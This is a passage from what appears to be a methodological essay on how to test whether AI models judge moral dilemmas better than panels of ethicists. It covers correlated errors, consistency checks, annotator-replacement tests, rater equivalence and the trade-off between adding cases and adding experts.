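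Some later versions of the model add the difficulty of each case, but most keep the independence assumption. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that the assumption fits AI judges poorly because they have overlapping training data, similar designs and often the same prompts. Ethicists with the same education and reading list have a milder form of this problem.

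When every rater makes the same mistake, no weighting can correct it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 51 items on which all nine AI judges were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the researchers could tell which model to trust only because they had the answers.

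### What could stand in for correct answers?

Even a modest number of cases with known answers would help. To show that r is above 50% when it is really 70%, an evaluator needs about 40 cases that the majority gets wrong (for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success). If the majority of five experts is wrong on 16% of cases, as with the 70%-accurate experts above, finding those 40 takes about 250 cases with known answers. In other fields, such answers often arrive later. Resnick and colleagues mention biopsies for radiologists, real outcomes for forecasters and investigations for fraud detection. Ethics has no equivalent, so an evaluator has to look for substitutes.

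One substitute is consistency. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains 218 pairs of dilemmas. Both dilemmas in a pair have the same two possible outcomes, but the default is reversed. In the first version of one pair, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if told to. In the second, the friend will do it unless told not to. A model that answers "no" to both "Will you have it done?" and "Will you stop it?" lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second.

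If the two versions are morally equivalent, at least one answer in every inconsistent pair is wrong, so the error rate is at least half the rate of inconsistency. Gemma-3-12B was inconsistent on 56% of the pairs, which implies that at least 28% of its answers were wrong. Llama-3.1-70B, the most consistent of the eight models, was inconsistent on 16%, implying at least 8%. Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas that divided five AI personas, each following a different moral theory. These dilemmas produced more omission bias than a random selection did, so the error rates on ordinary cases are probably lower.

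The same reasoning applies to people. At least 47% of the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study would have answered the rescue problem differently under the other wording. If the wording makes no moral difference, at least about 24% of the answers to that problem were wrong.

Consistency checks only give a minimum for the error rate, because a perfectly consistent model could still be wrong about everything. They can therefore refute a claim of high accuracy, but they can't show that a model is more accurate than the experts. Improving one kind of consistency can also create a new problem. When Lee and colleagues prompted models to consider moral principles before answering, omission bias fell, but some models shifted towards recommending action in both versions.

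The checks also depend on judging two versions to be equivalent. Deontologists who think doing harm is worse than allowing it could defend answering "no" in both versions of some dilemmas. Trivial changes avoid this objection. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' verdicts were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". No moral theory can justify that sensitivity, but an evaluator who doesn't find it has ruled out only one crude kind of error.

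Experts' later judgments are another possible substitute. An evaluator could record the model's verdicts, ask the ethicists to reconsider each case some months later, and look at the cases where the model had disagreed with their original majority. If the ethicists moved to the model's verdict on most of these cases, that would be some evidence that the model was right. They shouldn't see the model's verdicts or explanations beforehand, because the explanations might persuade them whether or not they were sound. *A moral Turing test* also found that people agreed more with justifications they believed came from a human, whatever the real source.

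This test assumes that reflection leads towards the truth, and the evidence for that is mixed at best. In Studdiford and Lupyan's study, a second group of 70 people who were shown the questions they had got wrong tended to repeat their errors and even justified them. Reflection also did not detectably reduce the order and wording effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments. Errors that survive reflection are probably also the ones experts are most likely to share.

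A second AI model is a weak source of independent verdicts. Hossain and colleagues tested frontier models from three companies on judging AI answers. Each was right on 91 to 93% of items, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. If two leading models both reject the ethicists' majority verdict, their agreement counts for much less than two independent votes against it.

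Finally, an evaluator can use cases on which nearly everyone agrees. In the running example, the model contradicted all five ethicists on 4 of the 80 unanimous cases. If the unanimous verdicts are right, the model was wrong on 5% of the clearest cases. This test can catch a bad model, but no model can beat the ethicists on it, because they score 100% by definition. It also provides no information about r, because treating the unanimous verdicts as correct leaves no cases that the majority gets wrong.

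Evaluators could avoid this problem by writing cases in which the principle is undisputed but hard to apply, such as choosing which of two complicated vaccination schedules would save more lives when everything else is equal. The answers could be calculated, as in the counting tasks in Xu and colleagues' study, and ethicists would sometimes get them wrong. A model that did well on these cases would show that it calculates better than the ethicists, but it could still share their mistakes about which principles are right.

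## Is the model better than a single expert, and how many experts is it worth?

Evaluators who don't know the correct answers can compare a model with experts by using other experts' verdicts as the standard. Several statistical tests check whether a model could take one expert's place on a panel. Rater equivalence gives the number of experts whose combined verdicts would score as well as the model. All these methods measure agreement with experts, so a model that shares the experts' mistakes can do well on them.

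### Leaving out one expert at a time

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test for researchers who want to replace some of their human annotators with a language model. At least three people judge the same cases. The researcher then leaves out each person in turn and checks, case by case, whether the model or that person agrees with more of the others.

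In the running example, five ethicists and a model judged 200 cases. Suppose the ethicists dissent equally often and the model sides with each of them about equally often. If we leave out the first ethicist and use the other four as the standard, the model is ahead on 24 cases, the first ethicist is ahead on 14, and they tie on 162. The model is ahead where the first ethicist took the minority side and the model didn't. The first ethicist is ahead on the 4 cases where the model contradicted everyone and on 10 where it sided with a lone dissenter. In most of the ties, they gave the same verdict.

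A tie counts for both sides. The model therefore does at least as well as the ethicist on 186 cases (93%), and the ethicist does at least as well as the model on 176 (88%). Calderon and colleagues call these shares advantage probabilities. The model wins against the ethicist if

model's advantage probability > ethicist's advantage probability − ε

by more than luck would explain. The margin ε is a concession to the model, because its labels cost much less than a person's. They suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.

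With a margin of 0.2, the model has to beat 0.68, and it does so by 0.25. A paired t-test divides this lead by its standard error, about 0.031 here, and the result is about 8, far too large to be luck.

Five ethicists mean five tests, and each is another chance for a lucky win. Calderon and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. The researcher ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with

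(i ÷ m) × 0.05 ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

For five tests, these thresholds rise from 0.0044 to 0.0219. The researcher finds the largest p-value that is no higher than its threshold, and counts that test and all those ranked before it as wins. On average, at most 5% of the wins will be false. The correction is valid even when tests depend on one another, as these do because each ethicist helps to score the others.

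The winning rate is the share of experts the model wins against, and the model passes if this rate is at least 0.5. In the example, the model wins against all five ethicists, so its winning rate is 1.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews and images of skin lesions, with six models from 2024 or earlier. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. None of the datasets consisted of moral dilemmas.

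Calderon and colleagues rank models by the average advantage probability, which is about 93% in the example. That figure can easily mislead, because the ethicists' average advantage probability against the model is 88%. Ties also make the test too easy when one verdict dominates. In a task that involved rating the factual consistency of summaries, 89% of the human ratings were 5, the top score. Mistral-7B, a small model, also gave mostly fives, so its average advantage probability was 0.87, compared with about 0.45 for the other models. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass, and they suggest giving more weight to cases whose majority verdict is rare. A panel of ethicists who judge almost everything permissible would need the same correction.

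### What a pass shows

The alternative annotator test is a non-inferiority test, so a pass shows only that the model is not worse than the experts by more than the margin. The table shows its results for three models that judge the running example's 200 cases.

| Model | Agreement with a random ethicist | Cases ahead of a typical ethicist | Cases behind | Wins with ε = 0.2 | Wins with ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
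| Original model | 74% | 24 | 14 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Weaker model | 61% | 20 | 40 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Always gives the majority verdict | 82% | 36 | 0 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The weaker model wins against all five ethicists with the margin recommended for experts, even though it contradicts all of them on 24 of the 80 unanimous cases. It also disagrees with the majority on 20 of the 4–1 splits and half of the 3–2 splits. The ethicists agree with one another 70% of the time, and the model agrees with them much less often. It does worse than each of them twice as often as it does better.

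To test whether a model is better than the experts, the evaluator can set ε to zero. The original model fails this test. Its p-values are about 0.05 for three of the ethicists and 0.035 for the other two, all above the highest threshold of 0.0219, so its lead of about five percentage points could be luck. To test for a meaningful lead, the evaluator can use a negative margin. For example, ε = −0.05 requires evidence of a lead of more than five points.

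Calderon and colleagues also recommend a margin of zero for testing whether models outperform people, but for tasks with known answers, such as exams. They describe a model that scores 70 on an exam where three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but outscores only one of the three people, so its winning rate is 0.33. When ethicists supply the standard, passing with a margin of zero shows only that at least half of them agree less well with the rest of the panel than the model does.

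The choice of margin can decide the result. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with margins above 0.3, and nearly all failed with margins below 0.05. In their simulations with a margin of 0.2, a model passed with fewer than 50 cases when it was exactly as error-prone as the people.

They recommend the largest margin for experts because experts are expensive and sometimes unavailable. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to pay for more labels, but not for someone claiming that a model beats experts, because the larger margin lets the model fall further behind ethicists than behind crowd workers and still pass.

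### Replacing one verdict per case

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to judge many of the same cases, which may be hard to arrange with busy ethicists. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement. Their test works as follows:

1. Draw a new set of cases at random from the original ones, allowing repeats.
2. Pick three human verdicts at random for each case, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha for this all-human panel.
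3. Replace one of the three verdicts on each case with the model's, and calculate alpha again for the mixed panel.
4. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add a margin.
5. Repeat these steps several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin adapts to how much people disagree. For panels of three, it is

0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

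so the model may increase disagreement by up to a tenth. For larger panels the margin shrinks, because replacing one verdict has less effect on them.

If half of all verdicts in the running example are "permissible", the ethicists' alpha is 0.40 and the margin is 0.06, so the lowest acceptable alpha for a mixed panel is 0.34. Two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the model, which agrees with an ethicist 74% of the time. This raises average agreement from 70% to 72.7% and alpha to about 0.45. A model that agreed with an ethicist about 65.5% of the time would give an alpha of 0.34. Given enough cases, a model could therefore pass even if it agreed with ethicists four points less often than they agree with each other. The weaker model in the table, at 61%, would fail.

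Omar and colleagues tried the new test on simulated people and models whose random errors they controlled. With 200 cases, 98% of the models that were less error-prone than the people passed, and fewer than 5% of the more error-prone models did. With 100 cases, 88% of the better models passed. At any given rate of wrong passes, the new test accepted more of the better models than the alternative annotator test did. But the error settings for models and people were either equal or at least 10 percentage points apart, so these figures don't show how often a slightly worse model would pass.

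Omar and colleagues also simulated people and models that tended to make the same mistakes, and the rate of wrong passes stayed below 5%. In these simulations, people still gave the correct answer more often than any wrong one. The simulations therefore don't cover cases that mislead most experts, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with people.

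The tests on real data covered 201 pairs of models and datasets, drawn from 18 models and 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 pairs (35%) with a standard prompt and in 95 (47%) with each model's best prompt, although trying up to five prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness.

Of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, 12 lowered agreement, but by little enough to stay within the margin. Another 49 raised it, though a higher alpha in a sample could be due to chance. To test for superiority, an evaluator would set the margin to zero, so the mixed panel's alpha would have to exceed the human panel's in at least 95% of the repetitions.

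One dataset, of small photographs of objects, had known answers, and people were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is evidence that the test works for tasks on which people are nearly always right.

The dataset closest to expert moral judgment was *Scruples*, which records lay people's verdicts. Alpha among the human verdicts was 0.38. Replacing one of three verdicts with Gemini-3.1 Pro's raised it to 0.45, while using Qwen3-14B's lowered it to 0.10. Since two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the model, 0.45 implies an alpha of roughly 0.49 between Gemini and a single person. Gemini therefore seems to agree with people on moral questions noticeably more than they agree with one another, which is what we would expect from a model that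 predicts common opinion well.

Omar and colleagues advise using the test only if the human alpha is at least 0.2. A model that answers at random has an alpha of about zero with everyone, so adding it to a panel of three removes about two thirds of the panel's alpha. If the human alpha is 0.2, the loss is about 0.13, which exceeds the margin of 0.08, so the model fails. At 0.05, the loss is only 0.03, which is within the margin of 0.095, so the model can pass. In their simulations, random models started to pass when the human alpha fell below 0.1.

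An evaluator can't assume that ethicists will meet this minimum, because rewording one of three PhilPapers questions lowered philosophers' kappa from about 0.37 to 0.01.

A model can pass against a mixed group and still fail against one of its subgroups. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues drew verdicts from all raters. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. A study of ethicists could run the test separately for consequentialists and deontologists if it had at least three verdicts from each school on every case.

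The Statistical Turing Test checks whether a model is indistinguishable from a person, rather than whether it is better. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replace each person in a group with the model in turn and test whether the group's alpha stays within a margin. They base the margin on the difference in alpha between two groups of people. A model fails if it makes the group agree much more or much less, so a model that was much better than the experts could fail for that reason.

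He and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but failed on judging the truth of politicians' statements (p = 0.155). It failed because the margin was too uncertain, at 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.030. This isn't evidence that the model was worse, since alpha was 0.098 without it and 0.100 with it. Replacing one person in a group of 43 also made little difference, and even random answers only lowered alpha to 0.090.

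### Scoring against one rater at a time

Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a model against individual verdicts when the target is the range of ethicists' considered views. If 60% of ethicists would condemn the nurse's silence, a model that condemns it should score 0.6 on this case. A randomly chosen ethicist has a 60% chance of agreeing with the model, so scoring against one ethicist is unbiased, meaning it gives the right result on average. Averaging over several ethicists makes the estimate depend less on which ones happen to be chosen.

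Scoring the model against a majority verdict gives a different result, because majority voting exaggerates whichever view is more common. If 60% of ethicists agree with the model, it would match the majority of three ethicists 65% of the time, the majority of five 68% of the time, and the majority of a very large panel almost always.

This exaggeration can change which of two models comes out ahead. Suppose that ethicists split 55–45 on 60 cases and 95–5 on another 40. The first model goes against the majority view on 10 of the clear cases, and the second does so on 20 of the close ones. Scored against the majority verdict of a very large panel, the first model gets 90% and the second 80%. Scored against single ethicists, the first gets 62% and the second 69%, because almost half of ethicists agree with the second model on those 20 close cases.

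The averaging method assumes that the verdicts express what the ethicists really think. If some are slips, such as a misread case or a wrong click, the average score may not equal the share of ethicists who would agree with the model on reflection.

If there are correct answers, the choice of method also depends on whether a mistake does the same harm in an obvious case as in a borderline one, a condition Resnick and colleagues call equanimity. In their example, a missed tumour does the patient the same harm whether 90% of radiologists would have seen it or only 60%. But missing the obvious tumour may be worse for the hospital, because it carries more legal risk.

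Averaging over single raters suits the hospital because it gives clear cases more weight. Testing whether a model is correct more often than ethicists requires counting every mistake equally, as the patient does, and neither scoring method is reliable for that. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, one model is right on 74% of items and another on 64%. Scored against a single rater, the better model is barely ahead, at 61.5% to 61.4%. Scored against the majority of three raters, it falls slightly behind, at 63.1% to 63.3%.

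### Why a claim against a whole panel needs a second panel

If the five ethicists' majority verdict is the standard, the panel as a whole scores 100% by definition, and a model can at best match it. The original model's 80% therefore isn't evidence that the panel is better.

Leaving out one ethicist at a time doesn't solve this problem. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible strategy in their test is to always give the whole panel's majority verdict. If the omitted ethicist voted with the majority, the two tie. If the ethicist dissented, the majority verdict wins because it agrees with more of the remaining ethicists. The test can therefore show that a model beats individual members, but not that it beats their combined judgment.

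A claim that the model beats the panel's combined judgment therefore needs separate benchmark and evaluation panels. To compare a model with five ethicists, the evaluator needs at least six, because someone outside the five has to supply the standard. With ten, there are 1,260 ways to choose one ethicist as the standard and five as the benchmark panel, so the evaluator can average over many combinations and make fuller use of each person's verdicts.

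The two panels don't have to come from the same population. An evaluator could use lay people as the benchmark panel and ethicists as the evaluation panel to test whether a model predicts ethicists' verdicts better than a group of lay people does. But this wouldn't show that the model is better than the ethicists. Separating the panels also doesn't remove errors that both panels share.

### Power curves and rater equivalence

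A power curve shows how the benchmark panel's score changes as the panel grows. When experts split 70–30 on every case, the score rises from 58% for a single expert to 66% for the majority of nine, and no panel can score above 70% except by luck.

The model's rater equivalence is the panel size at which this curve reaches the model's score. A model that scored 66% would be worth about nine experts, although it would beat a single expert by only eight percentage points. A model that always gave the more common verdict would score 70% and have an infinite rater equivalence.

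For the five ethicists in the running example, the curve rises from 70% with one or two ethicists to 73% with three or four. Adding a second or fourth ethicist doesn't raise the curve because a coin toss has to settle the ties. The model's 74% is above the whole curve. Since one of the five ethicists has to act as the standard, the benchmark panel can have at most four members, and the evaluator can report only that the model's rater equivalence is at least four.

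Even that is uncertain. With 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the model's score is roughly 70% to 78%. If we treat the curve as exact, the lower end of that interval corresponds to about two ethicists and the upper end is above the whole curve. Resnick and colleagues show that estimates based on few cases also tend to be too high. Power curves usually flatten as panels grow, so overestimating the model's score raises the estimated number of experts more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

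Resnick and colleagues calculated rater equivalence for an early model that detected personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, each labelled by 10 to 20 people. The model gave probabilities, so they used cross-entropy, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes. The model was worth 4.24 raters as published and 7.63 after they calibrated its probabilities so that, for example, people judged about 70% of the comments it rated at 70% to be attacks. The 7.63 means a panel with eight raters on 63% of the comments and seven on the rest. The model's developers had reported that it did better than three raters but worse than five, but they scored it against the majority of ten raters and used a different sample of comments.

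A second model, which predicted how credible people would find news events, had a rater equivalence of 0.48. This means it scored as well as an evaluator would by asking one person to rate 48% of the events and using the overall average for the rest. It was hard to tell how uninformative the model was from its published precision and recall, which were 50 to 75%.

Rater equivalence also depends on how the evaluator combines the benchmark panel's verdicts. In a third study, Resnick and colleagues used Reddit votes to predict which of two images people would prefer. The votes were worth 2.39 raters when the researchers combined the raters' answers in the best way, which accounts for how often early answers predict later ones. When they used only the share of raters who preferred each image, the votes seemed to be worth 11.41 raters. After one answer, that share is always 0% or 100%, and cross-entropy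 heavily penalizes such overconfidence. Combining ethicists' verdicts poorly could likewise make a mediocre model look as good as a large panel.

The members of all these benchmark panels judge independently. Hospital ethics committees discuss cases before they decide, and a member may notice a fact or an argument that changes everyone's mind. A model with a rater equivalence of five matches the pooled votes of five people who judged independently. To compare it with a committee of five, an evaluator would have to let the committee deliberate and then score its decisions against the judgments of ethicists who were not on it.

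## How many experts and how many cases does a comparison need?

An evaluator who can pay for 5,000 expert verdicts could ask one ethicist about each of 5,000 cases, or 25 ethicists about each of 200. Some researchers recommend a single verdict per case and others recommend dozens, largely because they study different kinds of comparison.

### The case for one verdict per case

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, ask how to distribute a fixed number of verdicts across cases to find the more accurate of two models. They assume that every case has a correct yes-or-no answer and that each rater gives it with probability above one half. Both models are scored against the raters' majority verdict on each case. They prove that, when the total number of verdicts is large enough, collecting one verdict per case gives the best chance of picking the better model. They have no proof for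 small totals, but a computer search through billions of settings found no exception.

Noisy verdicts make the better model's lead look smaller than it is. When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no case, exactly one of them is right. A correct verdict credits that model, and a wrong verdict credits the other one, so

measured lead = (2q − 1) × true lead

Suppose a model is right on 75% of cases and experts on 70%, and their errors are all independent. If the evaluator scores the model and one expert against another expert's verdicts, q is 0.7 and the factor is 0.4, which reduces the model's true lead of 5 points to a measured lead of 2 points. The number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the measured lead, so the evaluator needs about six times as many cases as it would if the correct answers were known (1 ÷ 0.4² = 6.25).

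How many that is depends on the power the evaluator wants. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, explain that for two models scored on the same cases it depends on the expected lead and on how often the two get the same result. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a good approximation is

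cases = 7.85 × (d − g²) ÷ g²

where g is the measured lead and d is the share of cases on which the two give different verdicts. In this example d is 0.40, and the evaluator would need about 1,250 cases with known answers. The table shows what happens when experts supply the answers.

| Experts scoring each case | Their majority is right | Measured lead | Cases needed | Scoring verdicts | Total with one benchmark verdict per case |
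|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 2.0 points | 7,800 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 3 | 78% | 2.8 points | 3,900 | 11,700 | 15,500 |
| 5 | 84% | 3.4 points | 2,800 | 13,800 | 16,500 |
| 9 | 90% | 4.0 points | 1,900 | 17,500 | 19,400 |

The column of scoring verdicts follows Dorner and Hardt's theorem. Using three experts per case instead of one multiplies the measured lead by 1.42, but using the same number of verdicts to cover three times as many cases reduces the noise by a factor of 1.73.

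The last column adds the cost of the benchmark expert's verdict on every case, which the evaluator must pay when one side of the comparison is a person. With that cost included, one scoring expert per case is no longer cheaper than three. Dorner and Hardt allow for this kind of exception, since their advice assumes that an extra case costs nothing beyond its scoring verdicts. Writing a good dilemma also takes time.

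The theorem also covers only two possible verdicts, and it applies to ranking models, not to measuring their accuracy. It can fail if the experts' mistakes favour the worse model. Suppose only the better model is right on 20% of cases, where each expert is right 60% of the time, and only the worse model is right on another 15%, where each expert is right 90% of the time. Scored against single experts, the better model appears 8 points behind, and adding cases makes the wrong ranking more certain. Scored against the majority of 51 experts, it is 2 points ahead. Pooling helps here because each expert is more likely to be right than wrong on every case, but it would increase the error on cases that mislead most experts.

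Many comparisons are too small. Card and colleagues estimate that a popular film-review test with 1,821 items could reliably detect leads of about 1 point, but the improvements researchers had claimed on it averaged 0.57 points.

### Why other studies ask for dozens of raters

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) make a very different recommendation. They fitted statistical distributions to people's ratings of toxic and offensive posts, then used these to simulate a pool of human raters and two models. One model drew its answers from the same distribution as the people, and the other from a slightly distorted version. The researchers then checked how many cases and ratings a test needed to tell the two models apart.

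Their main score was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating and the human raters' mean rating. With this score, even a comparison with 1,000 cases needed at least 25 raters per case, or 25,000 ratings. When they instead counted the cases on which one model came closer than the other, adding cases helped more than adding raters.

A small calculation shows why absolute error rewards more raters. Suppose ethicists rate acts from 1 to 7, and individual ratings scatter around the true average with a standard deviation of 1.5. One model always gives the true average, and another is always half a point too high. Measured against a single ethicist's ratings, the perfect model's average error is only 0.07 points smaller, because the ethicist's own scatter swamps both models' errors. Measured against the average of 25 ethicists, it is 0.27 points smaller. The number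 of cases needed falls from about 400 to about 11, which more than pays for the 25-fold increase in ratings per case. (Eleven cases would still be far too few to represent moral questions in general.)

With yes-or-no verdicts, pooling experts can't reduce the number of cases needed nearly as much. At q = 0.7, even a panel that is always right reduces it only by a factor of about six.

Homan and colleagues also gave their simulated models as many answers per case as there were human raters, so adding raters made the models' averages steadier as well as the humans'. If a model gives one fixed verdict per case, adding raters steadies only the human average, so the evaluator benefits less.

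Their simulations treat every rating as if it came from a new person. In real studies the same people rate many cases, and a strict rater is strict throughout. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters using DICES, a dataset in which 123 raters each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They built thousands of artificial studies from it by drawing conversations and raters at random, with repeats allowed. In one version they drew new raters for each conversation. In the other they kept one set of raters for all conversations, which preserves each person's habits.

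Pandita and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a budget of 1,000 ratings to detect a model with 30% of its answers randomly altered. With mean absolute error as the score, the best division was 25 conversations with 40 raters each when the raters changed, and 10 conversations with 100 raters each when they stayed the same. These figures are specific to that budget and that task, and are not minimums. They tried at most 100 raters per conversation, so the best number could be higher.

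Pandita and colleagues found a different pattern for accuracy, which they measured by comparing each model's most common answer with the raters' most common answer. On DICES, the best number was 40 raters per conversation, whether or not they accounted for raters' habits. On a dataset of toxic comments, it was one rater per comment, as Dorner and Hardt would predict. But when they accounted for the same raters having judged batches of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500. Raters' habits can therefore increase the total number of ratings needed without changing the best number of raters per case.

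Most of these datasets come from crowd workers, so a study of professional raters is a useful check. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had 13 professional translators mark errors in machine translations, three to a document. They simulated smaller studies and checked how often repeating a study would preserve the significant differences between systems. Using one translator per document gave more stable rankings than two translators on half as many documents. Rankings were also much more stable when the same translator judged every system's version of a document, because a harsh translator then penalised all the systems alike.

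| Study | What the score compares | Who the raters are | Best use of a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorner and Hardt | Each model's verdict with a majority verdict | A new rater for every verdict | One verdict per case |
| Homan and colleagues | Average ratings | A new rater for every rating | Many ratings per case |
| Pandita and colleagues, DICES | Average ratings | The same people on every case | Even more ratings per case |
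| Riley and colleagues | Systems' average quality scores | A small pool of professionals | One rating per item |

For moral verdicts, whether to add experts or cases depends on the claim. To find out which of two models is more often right, an evaluator should collect many cases with few verdicts each. Measuring how close a model comes to ethicists' average rating requires many ethicists per case. A comparison between a model and ethicists needs at least two ethicists on every case, so that one's verdict can be scored against the other's.

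### How reliable is a panel's average?

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of raters an average needs. The version for two halves of a panel is a special case. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

(k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A single rater's reliability, r, is the expected correlation between two raters who judge the same cases. If r is 0.3, a panel needs 10 members for a reliability of 0.8 and 21 for 0.9. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 takes 11 more raters because each new rater removes less noise than the one before. If r were 0.5, panels of 4 and 9 would be enough.

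With r = 0.3, the noise ceiling (the square root of reliability) is 0.55 for one rater, 0.90 for ten and 0.95 for 21. Going from ten raters to 21 therefore changes a model's score very little, and the evaluator might do better to collect the extra verdicts on new cases.

The formula counts shared errors as signal, because they look like real agreement. To see what they cost, we need the correlation between the experts' errors, ρ, rather than between their verdicts. Ten experts are then worth

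k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 2.7

independent experts if ρ is 0.3. This is the formula that Hossain and colleagues applied to AI judges, and they note that it has a ceiling. However many experts join the panel, the effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 3.3 here. A hundred experts would be worth only about 3.26. Recruiting ten experts whose errors are less alike, with ρ at 0.1, would raise the figure to 5.3.

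*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* shows how much a panel can lose when its members' errors are correlated. Nine AI models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the answer most of 100 human annotators gave was counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72% of the items, while the majority of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Panels of five were already equivalent to 1.96 independent judges on average, so the last four judges added little independent information.

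Simulated panels of ten people did better on three such datasets, where they were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. But the answer key came from the same people, so any mistake that most of them made counted as correct. These figures therefore leave out the kind of shared error that matters most in ethics. Nobody can calculate ρ for ethicists without known answers, so 0.3 is a planning assumption, not an estimate.

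### Why experts have to be sampled too

In the running example, the model agrees with a randomly chosen ethicist on 74% of the 200 cases, and two ethicists agree with each other on 70%. The usual test is whether this 4-point lead would hold up on other cases of the same kind. Passing it supports a claim only about these five ethicists. For a claim about ethicists in general, the lead also has to hold up with five other ethicists, who may dissent more or less often.

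Standard tests that treat all judgements as independent, even when the same person made many of them, produce false findings. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had 60 people judge summaries written by different systems and estimated how much the judges differed in severity and in which systems they preferred. They then simulated studies of equally good systems, with 100 documents and three judgements per summary. When the same three people judged everything, these tests found a difference in about 40% of the studies, instead of the intended 5%. With 60 judges the rate was still about 8%.

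Few published studies let readers check for this problem. Of the 95 human evaluations of summaries that Steen and Markert surveyed, only 26 fully described who had judged what, and almost all of those had a small group judge every summary.

A mixed-effects model deals with the problem by treating both ethicists and cases as random samples. It splits each measured lead into four parts: the overall lead, an amount specific to the ethicist, an amount specific to the case, and a remainder. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give the standard errors for many such designs. If k experts all judge the same N cases, the standard error of the overall lead is

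√(E ÷ k + C ÷ N + R ÷ (k × N))

where E is the variance of the lead between experts, C is its variance between cases, and R is the variance of the remainder. Adding cases shrinks the second and third terms but does nothing to the first. If the number of experts stays fixed, power therefore levels off below 100%, however many cases they judge. Judd and colleagues warn psychologists about the opposite shortage, because studies in one field they cite averaged 80 participants but only 12 stimuli. Tests of AI models usually have plenty of cases and very few experts.

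Two-way resampling, a form of bootstrapping, serves the same purpose with fewer assumptions. In each repetition, the evaluator randomly draws five ethicists from the five and, separately, 200 cases from the 200, allowing repeats in both, then recalculates the lead from those ethicists' verdicts on those cases. If the same ethicist is drawn twice, the evaluator should leave out that ethicist's perfect agreement with themselves. Pandita and colleagues used this method to keep each rater's habits intact.

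Neither method can make up for a sample of only five ethicists. When a standard deviation is estimated from five people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Resampling five people can also produce only 126 different panels.

### A plan for the five-ethicist example

We can calculate the lead for each case. When the model's answer matches the majority in a 4–1 split, it agrees with 80% of the ethicists, while pairs of ethicists agree 60% of the time, so its lead is 20 points. It trails by 40 points when its answer matches the lone dissenter's, and by 100 when it contradicts a unanimous panel. Across the 200 cases, the lead averages 4 points, with a standard deviation of 21.

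If the claim is only about these five ethicists, the standard error is 21 ÷ √200, or 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 7 points, so the lead is probably real. A new study with the same ethicists and 200 similar cases would have about 76% power to detect a true lead of 4 points, and 220 cases would bring it to 80%.

For a claim about ethicists in general, the evaluator also needs to know how much the model's lead varies from one ethicist to another. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points, so the model's lead over about two thirds of ethicists is between −1 and 9 points. This adds 5² ÷ 5 to the squared standard error and raises the standard error from 1.5 to 2.7 points. The interval now runs from about −2 to 10 points, so the evaluator can no longer conclude that the model is ahead.

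The table gives the approximate power of several designs to detect a true 4-point lead with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Each calculation uses the splits in the running example and the assumed 5-point variation between ethicists.

| Design | Ethicists | Different cases | Verdicts | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ethicists judge the same 200 cases | 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 26% |
| Five ethicists judge the same 1,000 cases | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 28% |
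| Twenty ethicists judge the same 200 cases | 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 76% |
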